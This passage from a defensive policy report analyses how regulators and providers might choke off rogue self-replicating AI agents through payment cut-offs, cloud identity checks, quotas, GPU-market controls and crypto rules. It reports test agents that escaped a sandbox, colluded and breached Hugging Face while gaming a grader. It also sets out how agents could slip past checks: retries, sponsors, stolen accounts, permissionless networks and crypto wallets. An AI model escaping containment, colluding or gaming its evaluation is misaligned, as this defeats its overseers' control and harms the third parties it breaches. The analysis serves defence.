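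| Single servers sold by MaxiDed | Hundreds of hosts | Replacements always on sale | Little | Customers who had prepaid |
| PayPal accounts of booters | New accounts, or methods that customers liked less | Often days | Far fewer booters could take PayPal, seven closed | Booter operators |
| Booter websites, December 2022 | Rival and returning booters | About six weeks | Attacks fell by 20% to 40% | Operators of the seized sites |

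The number of substitutes doesn't explain the results by itself. McColo had more potential replacements than any of the banks did, yet spam took four months to recover. Renting another server was easy, but the spammers probably also had to rebuild their botnets, because the old ones depended on servers they could no longer reach. A cut-off therefore lasts longer when there are fewer other suppliers and when the users haven't prepared for it.

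The timing of repeated action also mattered. The software manufacturer attacked each new account as it appeared, faster than the sellers could set up a reliable replacement. The effect of the first wave of booter takedowns wore off in six weeks, but the second wave came about five months after the first. Repeated action is practical only if each replacement is easy to find, which is why test purchases worked so well.

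Cutting off suppliers also worked better when the people who lost money could end the activity. Many software sellers gave up after losing revenue that banks had held back. When a hosting company shut down a server rented through MaxiDed, the customer bore the loss, and both the merchant and MaxiDed had already been paid.

### What carries over to AI agents

All these businesses needed paying customers, most of whom wanted to pay by card or PayPal. Closing the sellers' accounts hurt them largely because buyers did not switch to less convenient payment methods. An AI agent that sells services to the public would have the same weakness. But an agent may need only computing power. If it has a wealthy sponsor, earns cryptocurrency directly or runs on stolen computers, the evidence from merchant accounts is of little use in working out how to stop it.

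An agent that rents servers is in the same position as MaxiDed's customers, not the spam shops. Those customers rarely lost a server early and could easily find another, which is discouraging for defenders. But MaxiDed's records cover ordinary servers, so the comparison may understate defenders' chances against agents that need GPUs.

Test purchases would also be less useful. A shop sells to strangers, so an investigator can pose as a customer and trace the payment to the shop's bank. An agent that only buys computing sells nothing, so its suppliers would have to recognize it among their customers, or investigators would have to trace it from its activities.

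Some of the delays that helped defenders would probably be shorter against AI agents. Spammers had to rebuild their botnets themselves, and a capable AI agent might do comparable work much faster. But a bank still needs time to check a new merchant, however quickly the applicant works. Delays on the supplier's side are therefore likely to shrink less as AI improves, unless suppliers shorten them to win business.

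People can also give up. Operators closed their booters when the money ran out, and software sellers could look for other work. An agent built to keep itself running may continue for as long as it can pay for a server or get one for free. Arrests and warnings could deter the people who launch such agents, but not the copies already running.

Finally, a temporary cut-off, like a single sweep of running copies, leaves survivors that can multiply again. Suppose each copy of an agent runs for 20 days on average and starts two new ones in that time, and a cut-off as large as McColo's blocks 60% of new copies for four months. The reproduction number falls from 2 to 0.8, and a population of 1,000 shrinks to about 300. Once the agents have found other suppliers and the reproduction number is back at 2, the population returns to 1,000 in about 24 days. The cut-off would have a lasting effect only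 if defenders used those four months to find the remaining copies or to close the routes the agents would use next.

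## Identity checks and monitoring at cloud providers

A cloud provider that wants to refuse rogue AI agents has to tell them apart from its lawful customers. It can try to do this when a customer opens an account, or later by monitoring how the customer uses the account.

### What a provider can see and do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews, privacy policies and other public information to list what providers know about their customers.

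| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, card details, internet addresses, devices | Yes | Much of it |
| Hardware rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably with a loss of performance |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably with a loss of performance |
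| Code, data and models | Usually not | Does not apply |

Billing records are the most reliable of these data, but they show how much computing an account uses, not who is using it or why. Personal details could identify the customer, but customers can falsify many of them. Most providers have designed their systems so that they can't inspect a customer's code or data.

Providers can easily close accounts and routinely do. But in 2024 they could not find and stop every copy of a particular model without looking inside customers' workloads. This limits the sweeps described earlier, because a provider can delete only the copies in accounts it has already linked to a rogue agent, for instance through shared payment details. If it is unsure about an account, it can slow the workload or reduce the customer's computing power while it investigates.

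Providers also set quotas, which cap how much an account can rent until the provider approves more, and so affect how often an agent has to pass the identity check. Suppose R is 2 without checks, and a check stops 60% of attempts to open an account. If an account has room for only one copy, every new copy has to pass the check, and R falls to 0.8. If an account has room for ten, the agent needs 2.5 attempts on average to open one, and can then start nine more copies unchecked. Ten of every 11.5 attempts to start a copy succeed, so R falls only to about 1.7. A tight quota on new accounts can matter as much as the check, although it also slows lawful customers who are growing quickly.

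Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers in regulating AI. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they log how much computing each customer used, so that investigators can trace an incident. As verifiers, they check who their customers are and whether large workloads match what customers have declared. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. One example in the paper is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm.

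Providers are much better at some of these roles than others. They already keep detailed records. Their security is probably good enough against opportunistic attackers if customers handle their share of security, but not against well-resourced experts. The agents that got into Hugging Face's networks suggest that AI systems may no longer be just opportunistic attackers. Disabling a worm-like model wherever it runs is the hardest task, because the provider would first have to recognize the model.

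### Know-your-customer checks for large customers

A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies a customer's identity before or during service. Banks must run these checks to prevent money laundering. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government also require them of companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power.

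The provider would collect a customer's proof of incorporation, tax number and list of directors, along with the personal details of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would check these against government registries, ask what the computing was for, and watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose. It would report high-risk customers to the government. One suggested warning sign, unclear funding, could apply to a self-sovereign agent.

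Egan and Heim are mainly concerned with foreign militaries and developers of dangerous models, but in a footnote they also consider a model that acts like a computer worm and seeks more computing power, for example to copy itself. They recommend making sure that anyone who gets access to computing power is a legitimate legal entity, to keep rogue AI systems from acting without authorization.

An identity check could stop an agent that has no person or company behind it. It would be less effective against an agent with a willing human sponsor, who could pass the check with genuine documents. It would mainly deter such sponsors, because the provider's records could lead investigators to them. It also would not stop an agent that had taken over a lawful customer's account, since the provider would already have verified the owner.

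### Whether a threshold for training would catch small jobs

Egan and Heim would apply the checks only to customers above a certain total amount of computing. They suggest starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, one of the leading models at the time, at an estimated cost of $50 million. At a dollar an hour per copy, $50 million would run about 5,700 copies of an agent for a year. If each copy had its own account, every account would be far below the threshold.

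The proposal was not meant to catch such accounts. It focuses on training and explicitly excludes inference, the computing needed to run a finished model. But a worm-like model would mostly need inference to copy itself, so the proposal is poorly suited to addressing this danger, which it mentions in a footnote.

Monitoring is similarly biased toward large workloads. Heim and colleagues expected a leading training run in 2024 to stand out because it would keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular communication between them and little internet traffic. They thought providers could probably recognize very large-scale inference too. To keep the work manageable, however, providers would ignore the vast majority of workloads from the start as too small to involve the most advanced AI. A single copy of an agent would probably be among those.

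Providers could lower the cut-off, but they would make many more mistakes. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software trained on records of more than 3,000 workloads classified AI workloads with 95% accuracy. They warn that real workloads are more varied, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A 5% error rate produces 50 mistakes among 1,000 large customers, few enough for staff to investigate one by one, but 50,000 among a million small customers.

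Even perfect workload classification would show only that an account was running a language model around the clock, as many lawful businesses do. To identify a rogue agent, the provider would need other evidence, such as complaints from victims or a connection to an account it had already closed.

A large population of agents could exceed the threshold in total without any one account doing so. Banks have a similar problem with customers who split payments to stay below the amount that triggers a report. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to detect customers who divide a large project among several companies, but they note that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. Agents may be even harder to detect this way, because their jobs are already small and each copy can run on its own. Providers would have to discover that the accounts belonged together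 before adding up their use.

### The law in late 2026

The United States came closest to a rule for small accounts in January 2024, when the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign persons who open or maintain accounts of any size. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the rule would also have applied to foreign resellers of American services and would have required providers to report the use of their services for large AI training.

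The proposal concerned foreign customers, so it would have done little about an agent with an American sponsor. Industry also worried about the reports on AI training. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the trade group i2Coalition, asked Commerce to let providers rely on what customers certified about their AI models. The request is understandable because providers usually can't see the models, but a customer with something to hide could certify falsely.

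*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The department appears not to have issued a final version. The rule was based on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked the one on AI in January 2025.

Congress has tried to close a different gap, in the export controls that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, did not count cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 that month for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips.

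The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It was still pending in June 2026, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. A more basic problem is that the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as access by a "foreign person", and it is unclear how that would apply to a rogue agent with no owner.

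BIS has meanwhile used its existing powers over chips to issue an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing to companies headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

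These controls also apply only at a scale far above that of a single agent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined power, at one data centre or several linked ones. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790,000,000 units with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, so the new threshold is about 760 GPUs. An agent on a server with eight such GPUs would use about 1% of the threshold. Of the American measures, only the 2024 proposal clearly included small accounts.

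China's Cybersecurity Law of 2016 requires network operators to obtain users' real identities for services such as internet access and domain registration. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents, but its rules on verifying customers' details cover domain names, not cloud accounts. Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018 also impose security duties on cloud providers, without a general requirement to check customers' identities. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight has to be international, because AI work could otherwise move to countries with looser rules. A strict rule in one country may mainly lead rogue agents to use providers in other countries.

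### How well AI models open accounts

Identity rules are of limited use if AI agents can pass the checks. *RepliBench*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, tests the skills that a model would need to copy itself. It has 20 groups of tasks, including opening a cloud account and passing a simple identity check, and it simulates outside services where possible.

AISI tested seven leading models on 20 groups of tasks. In 15 groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This fell to nine groups on the hardest versions. The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and renting suitable servers, but all of them failed the identity check. AISI concluded that the models would face significant barriers to using ordinary financial services without human help.

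These scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. AISI found a clear upward trend and expected later models to do much better on the identity check. Some models also avoided tasks or stopped early, so the scores may have understated their abilities at the time. Newer models have since replicated from end to end in Anthropic's simplified tests. Real providers may have stricter checks than the simulated one, but defenders shouldn't count on models still failing a simple check.

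A check also has to withstand repeated attempts. If it stops 80% of them and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one account. A provider can reduce this risk by recognizing applicants it has already refused. But other providers will have no record of those refusals unless it shares them.

### Persistent identifiers and their critics

In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball proposes identifiers that agents would keep as they moved from one company to the next, as Americans keep a Social Security number for life. An agent working for a person would often have to be traceable to that person, who would need an identifier too. A self-sovereign agent would have its own. If it committed crimes, lawful businesses could refuse to serve it and its assets could be frozen, while law-abiding agents could keep trading. Ball wants people to remain free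 to speak anonymously online, but thinks nobody should be able to rent large-scale computing anonymously.

Identifiers could greatly reduce substitution. In the earlier model of blocked demand, suppose R₀ is 2 and the suppliers that check identifiers would otherwise host 80% of new copies. If 90% of the copies they refuse still find a host, R is 1.84. If only 30% do, R is 0.88 and the population dies out.

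That works only if a blacklisted agent can't get a new identifier. If each copy of an agent gets its own identifier, it starts with a clean record. Ball also considers tying identifiers to the model, so that crimes by some agents could lead to the blacklisting of every self-sovereign agent running on the same model. He suggests this would give the AI agents that develop future models a reason to align them well. Blacklisting by model would also punish law-abiding agents, and a provider that can't see inside a workload would struggle to confirm which model was running. Ball acknowledges that nobody is close to building such a system. He expects an effort led by the US government to fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes.

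Ball opposes a total ban on self-sovereign agents because he thinks it would push them from lawful work into crime, and he compares such a ban to the war on drugs. The strength of this argument depends on how many agents would do lawful work without a ban. Ball expects simple online work to pay poorly and crime to be more profitable at least sometimes, so many agents might choose crime even if lawful work were allowed. A ban would also take away the income of agents that couldn't support themselves through crime, and some of those would stop running. Ball's concern is strongest for agents that could commit crimes but would choose lawful work if they could get it.

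Identity rules also affect lawful customers. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that more reporting could lead to government overreach or misuse of the information. They think their scheme limits this risk because it concerns a small number of large companies, whereas privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR mainly protect individuals. This argument fails if the checks must cover small accounts, many of which belong to individuals.

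Egan and Heim expect the checks to cost little because only a few customers, all able to afford an enormous training run, would be above their threshold. A threshold low enough to catch single agents would also cover students and small firms. Checks that broad can be expensive, as they are in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime.

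Shell companies remain a problem because a company's papers can be valid without revealing who controls it. Egan and Heim pointed to a new rule requiring companies registered in the US to report their real owners from January 2024. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the US, so cloud providers can't rely on a government register to identify an American company's owners. Checks also need enforcement. American banks often failed to file required reports on large transactions until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reporting.

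As a compromise, providers could link identity checks to quotas. Anyone could rent a small machine with little more than a payment card, but customers would have to prove their identity before renting enough GPUs to run a capable model. This would spare most small customers the check as long as capable agents need expensive hardware. If small models become able to copy themselves on ordinary devices, as Anthropic has warned they might, providers would have to check even customers who rent the cheapest servers.

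## GPU rental markets, decentralized compute and stolen compute

An agent that the largest clouds turn away can try to rent GPUs from specialist companies or from people with idle machines. It may also steal computing power, in which case no seller gets a chance to check who the customer is.

### Suppliers outside the largest clouds

Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius specialize in renting out GPUs for AI, which they run in data centres. MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs* describes them as a middle tier that can offer serious computing power but generally lacks the security resources of the largest providers. A neocloud can refuse a customer, set a quota or close an account, so identity checks would work there if the company chose to run them.

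A GPU marketplace such as Vast.ai lists machines owned by others, from data centres with unsold capacity to individuals with a gaming computer. The renter pays the marketplace, which keeps a share and passes the rest to the owner. Both the marketplace and the owner can stop a job, but the owner may know little about the renter. Hardening the marketplace protects every machine it lists, except those their owners also list elsewhere.

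Token-based networks, such as Akash, use software to do much of a marketplace's work. Owners register their machines, the software matches them with renters, and a blockchain records the payments. If a network is permissionless, anyone can use it without approval, so no central office can refuse customers. The smallest cut, meaning the smallest set of points where a defender needs checks, could then include every machine owner. The real cut may be smaller, because many renters depend on a website run by one company, and they have to get tokens from somewhere.

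Cloud providers outside the three largest take in roughly $65 billion a quarter. That revenue is only a loose upper limit on this supply, because it includes other big clouds, such as Alibaba and Oracle, and a lot of computing without GPUs. The number of GPUs registered on a token network is a poor measure of its capacity, because a registered machine may be switched off, already rented or too small for the job.

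### What one copy costs to run

The memory a model needs depends mainly on its number of parameters, or weights. Developers often store a finished model's weights at reduced precision, such as four bits (half a byte) each. At four bits each, the weights of a trillion-parameter model, about the size of the largest open-weight models, take up 500 gigabytes (GB). An H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 640 GB, which is enough for the weights and leaves some room for the text the model is working on.

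Rents vary with GPU type, contract length and market conditions. The table assumes $3 an hour per GPU. Its last column shows how many copies could run around the clock if agents rented 1% of the computing sold outside the top three clouds, the same share as in the earlier estimate of spare capacity.

| Parameters | Memory for weights | GPUs per copy | Rent per hour | Copies on 1% of the supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
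| 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 | $3 | 98,000 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 8 | $24 | 12,000 |
| 10 trillion | 5,000 GB | 80 | $240 | 1,200 |

If rents were twice as high, the figures in the last column would halve. The 1% is also a guess, so the table is more useful for comparing models than for predicting the size of a population. Thousands of copies of a strong open-weight model could run outside the largest clouds before capacity became the limit, and many more copies of a small model could.

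Money is likely to be a tighter limit. A trillion-parameter copy at $24 an hour costs about $4,000 a week, whereas the blogging agent that Qu and colleagues mention reportedly earned $200 in a week. But one copy of the weights can run many agents at once, so a server with 20 agents that each earned $200 a week would roughly break even. There can therefore be many more agents than copies, although switching off a server would stop every agent running on it.

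Moving a 500 GB model over a home connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 11 hours. Between two data centres with a link 100 times as fast, it takes less than seven minutes. Transfer time therefore gives home computers some protection from large models, but does little to protect neoclouds.

### Whether defenders can close off the lawful supply

In 2024, AI safety researchers disagreed about whether defenders could keep AI agents from buying compute. Some thought it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on compute, and that a bigger operation would be easier to detect. Others replied that large numbers of untracked GPUs were spread around the world, that many sellers asked for hardly any identification, and that some countries would probably keep lax rules even if the US and its allies tightened theirs. One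 participant had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before, without an identity check.

Those who doubted that a lockdown would work still thought governments could keep rogue agents out of most of the world's GPU supply, and did not expect the agents to get 5% of it. They argued only that it would be hard to eliminate every last agent. In this report's terms, both sides expected defenders to be able to lower the ceiling on the number of copies, but they disagreed about whether the reproduction number R would stay above 1 among the remaining suppliers.

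In 2026, the cryptocurrency investor Haseeb Qureshi claimed that permissionless GPU networks already suffice for spreading AI agents. Whether he is right depends mostly on the size of the model. Running a thousand copies takes a thousand free GPUs if the model fits on one, but a trillion-parameter model would need 8,000 large GPUs, in groups of eight that are free at the same time.

Scattered gaming computers are a poor substitute for such groups. A high-end gaming card might have 24 GB of memory, so the weights of a trillion-parameter model would fill 21 of them. Each token, a word or part of a word, has to pass through all the machines in turn. If each step over the internet takes a twentieth of a second, the model produces about one token a second, and a 1,000-token reply takes more than 17 minutes. The machines could work on other replies in the meantime, but an agent that has to react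 quickly would be at a serious disadvantage. Networks that also list whole data-centre servers avoid this problem, so a defender should count those servers instead of all registered GPUs.

Renting from strangers has other drawbacks for an agent. Whoever controls a machine may be able to inspect the model, copy it or take the keys to its cryptocurrency wallet. Owners can also take their machines back. In the earlier example of a copy that runs for 20 days and starts a new copy every ten days, R falls from 2 to 0.8 if owners reclaim their machines after eight days on average, unless the agent moves each copy in time.

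Qureshi's claim is therefore plausible for small models but much less so for large ones. Small models are improving, so the same networks could support more capable agents next year without adding GPUs.

### Neoclouds as targets

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist of OpenAI, is more worried about agents breaking into neoclouds than renting from them. According to MindStudio, he warned in 2026 that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity and that the next agents to go rogue successfully will try to take one over to run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to improve their security substantially and asked companies with strong security models to help them.

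Break-ins can matter even if they rarely succeed, because one success could add many copies at once. A neocloud with 10,000 GPUs has room for 1,250 copies of a trillion-parameter model. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of taking over such a company during its lifetime, break-ins alone contribute 1.25 to R, which is enough for the population to grow. These numbers are invented, and the company could delete all the copies at once if it noticed them. Still, defenders should probably rank suppliers by the chance of a takeover multiplied by the number of GPUs an intruder would gain. Size matters, as it does for a hub, but a small company with very poor security may rank above a large one with good security.

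SemiAnalysis shares Sutskever's low opinion of neocloud security, as the title of its *most neoclouds suck at security* (2026) shows. Investor Sarah Guo, cited by MindStudio, says that many AI startups have moved into the neocloud business, whatever they originally set out to build. This probably means there are more inexperienced operators.

Attackers have already breached some companies in this market. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list recent breaches at Lightning AI, which offers GPUs in the cloud, and at Fireworks, which runs AI models for other companies. The Fireworks breach also affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. This kind of spread from supplier to customers would make a supplier a hub in the epidemic sense. Nanos and colleagues attribute attackers' growing interest in such companies to Anthropic's efforts to prevent distillation, the training of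 one model on another's output. That motive is unrelated to agents copying themselves, but an agent could use the same weaknesses.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Sutskever's warning followed the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards turned off. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but according to OpenAI's technical report, they got out on July 8 through a flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of the workers behind its dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

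Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did, and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn more about the program that scored their work, not to set up copies of themselves.

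The weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, though *…but have the weights left the server?* argues that OpenAI should have to demonstrate that no copy got out, while conceding that an escaped copy seems unlikely. Moving the weights would have required transferring far more data than the actual thefts did. At one point the agents downloaded a private file of 731 megabytes, and a trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per weight is almost 700 times as large. In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed a full escape as hypothetical, whereas breaking out of a test environment and breaking into other systems had both happened.

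OpenAI was slow to use the chokepoint it had in its own computers. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual activity, which staff traced to the test but decided they didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised package service offline on July 5 and resumed testing two days later. It linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only on July 20, 12 days after they reached the internet. By July 23, it had shut down the workloads it knew of from that family of internal models and locked down the weights, but it found and shut down one more version on July 29.

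Another part of the incident is more encouraging, because good isolation limited the damage at Modal, a cloud computing service, to one customer. The agents broke into an application that the customer had left open to the internet, took control of its container (the closed-off space in which it ran), and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI quotes Modal's statement that its own platform and the isolation between customers were not compromised.

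Some experts think people have read too much into the episode. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Vishal Misra of Columbia University, who says the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do and that the security of the test environment was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne calls it negligence. If they are right, better security would probably have prevented the break-in, which strengthens the case for hardening.

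In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, says that if an agent moved to GPUs elsewhere, its developer could no longer switch it off. He says the new host would have no reason to switch it off either, because the agent would be a paying customer or the people paying the bill wouldn't know it was there.

Cotra thinks that within six months, leading agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden deployment on an AI company's own computers. Such agents would have access to far more computing power than they could rent on a marketplace, and checks at outside suppliers would not affect them. Defenders would have to harden the AI companies themselves.

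### Stolen access to AI

Criminals already steal AI computing, a practice called LLMjacking. They usually start with stolen or carelessly exposed credentials for a cloud or AI account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) is based on break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated. In some of them, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some organizations they reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access, according to Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026).

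At $24 an hour each, $100,000 would pay for about 170 copies of a trillion-parameter model for a day. But thieves often use stolen access to query a model that an AI company hosts, so they never have the weights and the company can cut them off. Muncaster also lists renting GPUs on the victim's account among the uses of stolen access. This gives thieves more independence because they can run their own model.

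Compute theft can be very fast. Business Standard (2026) reports that in a May 2026 case investigated by the security firm CrowdStrike, an attacker used a stolen cloud identity to send nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. The account's permissions had blocked the attacker at first. Limits within an account can therefore be an obstacle, but they have to withstand attempts to raise them.

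Some groups specialize in stealing access, while others pool it and resell it to criminals. Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes an underground marketplace for stolen access that took PayPal and cryptocurrency. Resellers might be a better target than individual stolen accounts, since each one serves many buyers, but the records of MaxiDed, the host that resold other companies' servers, suggest that outsiders would have trouble finding these resellers.

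Most known compute thieves so far are people who want money. Symantec's researchers caught an attack program that differs in design, though perhaps not in motive, in a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the operators had built an agent to run on strangers' AI models and carry out up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Using other people's models saved the operators money and kept AI companies from banning their accounts. The decoy did not execute the agent's tools, so the finding is evidence of the operators' intent but not of the agent's abilities. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) also lists stolen cloud credentials among the ways future agents could gain resources.

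Identity checks at sign-up don't stop thieves from taking over lawful accounts, so hardening means making credentials harder to steal and less useful once stolen. For example, a spending cap of $1,000 a day would let a thief run fewer than two copies of a trillion-parameter model, however many GPUs the provider had free. Credentials that expire quickly and alerts for sudden changes in an account's behavior also help.

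### A worm that brings its own model

An agent that runs on the machines it infects doesn't need an account. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built such a worm in a laboratory and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The worm used an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU. When it took over a machine with a suitable GPU, it started another copy of the model there. Infected machines without a suitable GPU sent their queries to those that had one.

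The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm gained control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of infections in a run was about five generations. The researchers had given every machine a known type of weakness, so the percentage does not predict how far the worm would spread in a real company, but they also deliberately left out features that would have helped it hide.

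The model's makers could not have stopped the worm, because they had no part in running the model. Guan and colleagues call the safety controls of commercial AI platforms "structurally irrelevant" to such a worm. Cloud providers' identity checks are equally irrelevant. The owners of infected machines bear the worm's running costs and the attacker pays nothing for each new infection, so the number of vulnerable machines, especially those with a suitable GPU, limits its spread.

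Patching also works less well against an AI worm than against an ordinary one. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, relied on a fixed set of flaws, and a machine without those flaws was safe from it. The laboratory worm looked for weaknesses on each machine and worked out an attack for it, and it succeeded with three vulnerabilities that became public only after its model's training had ended. Agents can therefore switch between security flaws as well as between suppliers. Suppose that R is 3, that one flaw accounts for 20% of infections, and that patching it prevents only half of those infections because the worm finds another way in for the rest. Patching that flaw everywhere would lower R only to 2.7. For a worm that relied entirely on that flaw, it would lower R to zero.

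Unlike rented computing, the worm spreads by contagion in the ordinary sense, so the theory of targeted immunization applies to it more directly. The machines with GPUs are natural candidates for protection because the worm's copies on other machines depend on them for reasoning. If defenders hardened all of them, the worm could still infect other machines, but it would need a model running somewhere else. Missing a few would leave it with a working model. This is an inference from the worm's design rather than a result presented by Guan and colleagues, who stress that the worm had no single point of control whose removal would stop it.

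The researchers suggest better detection, stricter isolation between machines, and using a version of the same system to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker does. Isolation helps against an adaptive worm because it reduces how many machines the worm can try to attack, whichever flaws it finds.

All these measures depend on people who may have little reason to take them. The owner of an idle gaming computer may barely notice an infection. A cloud provider is often better placed than its customer to spot stolen access, but the customer gets the bill. If providers had to cover part of the fraudulent charges, they would have a stronger incentive to set low default spending caps and watch for sudden changes in use.

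## Card payments, cryptocurrency exchanges and stablecoin issuers

An agent that rents computing power has to move money from whoever pays it to the machine's owner. On the way, the money passes through companies that may be able to refuse, freeze or report it. Cryptocurrency passes through far fewer of these companies than ordinary money does.

### From an agent's income to its compute bill

Suppose an agent writes product descriptions for a small shop, which pays by card. The shop's card issuer must approve the payment, and a payment processor and its bank collect the money for the agent. The money then goes into a bank account, which the agent uses to pay for a server. Any of these companies can refuse a payment. The bank that holds the account can also freeze it, and in most countries must report suspicious activity to the authorities.

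An agent first needs an account. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) notes that banks ask for government-issued identification and that card networks require a business to have legal registration and a tax number. An agent has none of these. It could operate through a company, but the company would still need human directors or owners. It is therefore hard for an agent to gain access to card payments without a human sponsor. Even if it has one, a bank can later cut off that access, as happened to sellers of counterfeit software.

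A cryptocurrency wallet needs no such sponsor because it is essentially a pair of keys. Software picks a very large random number as the private key and calculates a public key and an address from it. To spend coins, the owner signs a payment with the private key. The network checks that the signature fits the address and that the address holds enough coins, but it doesn't check the owner's name. The protocol also has no way to disable a wallet, as *Self-Sovereign Agent* emphasizes.

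The shop could therefore buy coins through an on-ramp, a service that turns ordinary money into cryptocurrency, and send them to the agent's wallet. The agent could then use the coins to pay a compute supplier that accepts cryptocurrency, and the supplier could sell them for ordinary money through an off-ramp. Exchanges are the best-known companies that offer both services.

| Stage | Card or bank transfer | Cryptocurrency |
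|---|---|---|
| Client pays the agent | Card issuer, card network or processor can refuse | Client's exchange can refuse or report, if the client uses one |
| Agent holds the money | Bank can freeze and report | Stablecoin issuer can freeze its own tokens; bitcoin and ether have no issuer |
| Agent pays for computing | Card issuer or bank can refuse | Supplier can refuse |
| Supplier uses the money | Supplier's bank can freeze and report | Supplier's exchange can refuse, freeze and report |

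In the right-hand column, the exchanges are at the two ends, where one deals with the client and the other with the supplier. Neither has the agent as a customer.

### What exchanges have to ask their customers

Exchanges check identities because the law requires it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), through which governments coordinate their rules against money laundering, sets the international standard. In 2019, FATF extended its "travel rule" from banks to cryptocurrency companies. Under the rule, a company that sends coins for a customer must give the names of the sender and recipient to the company receiving the coins. Countries may relax the rule for transfers below $1,000 or €1,000. FATF cannot make law, but in 2025 it counted 99 jurisdictions that had passed a travel rule or were in the process of passing one.

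In the United States, exchanges must register with the Treasury as money services businesses, identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The American travel rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. The European Union's version has applied since the end of 2024 to transfers of any size between cryptocurrency companies. If an EU customer moves more than €1,000 to or from their own private wallet, the company must also verify that the customer controls it. Most on-ramps that take cards or bank transfers have similar duties.

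These rules bind companies, so an agent that pays from its own private wallet to a supplier's does not trigger the travel rule, whatever the amount. Even when a regulated company is involved, a compute bill may fall below both the FATF and the American thresholds. For example, a day on an eight-GPU server at $24 an hour costs $576.

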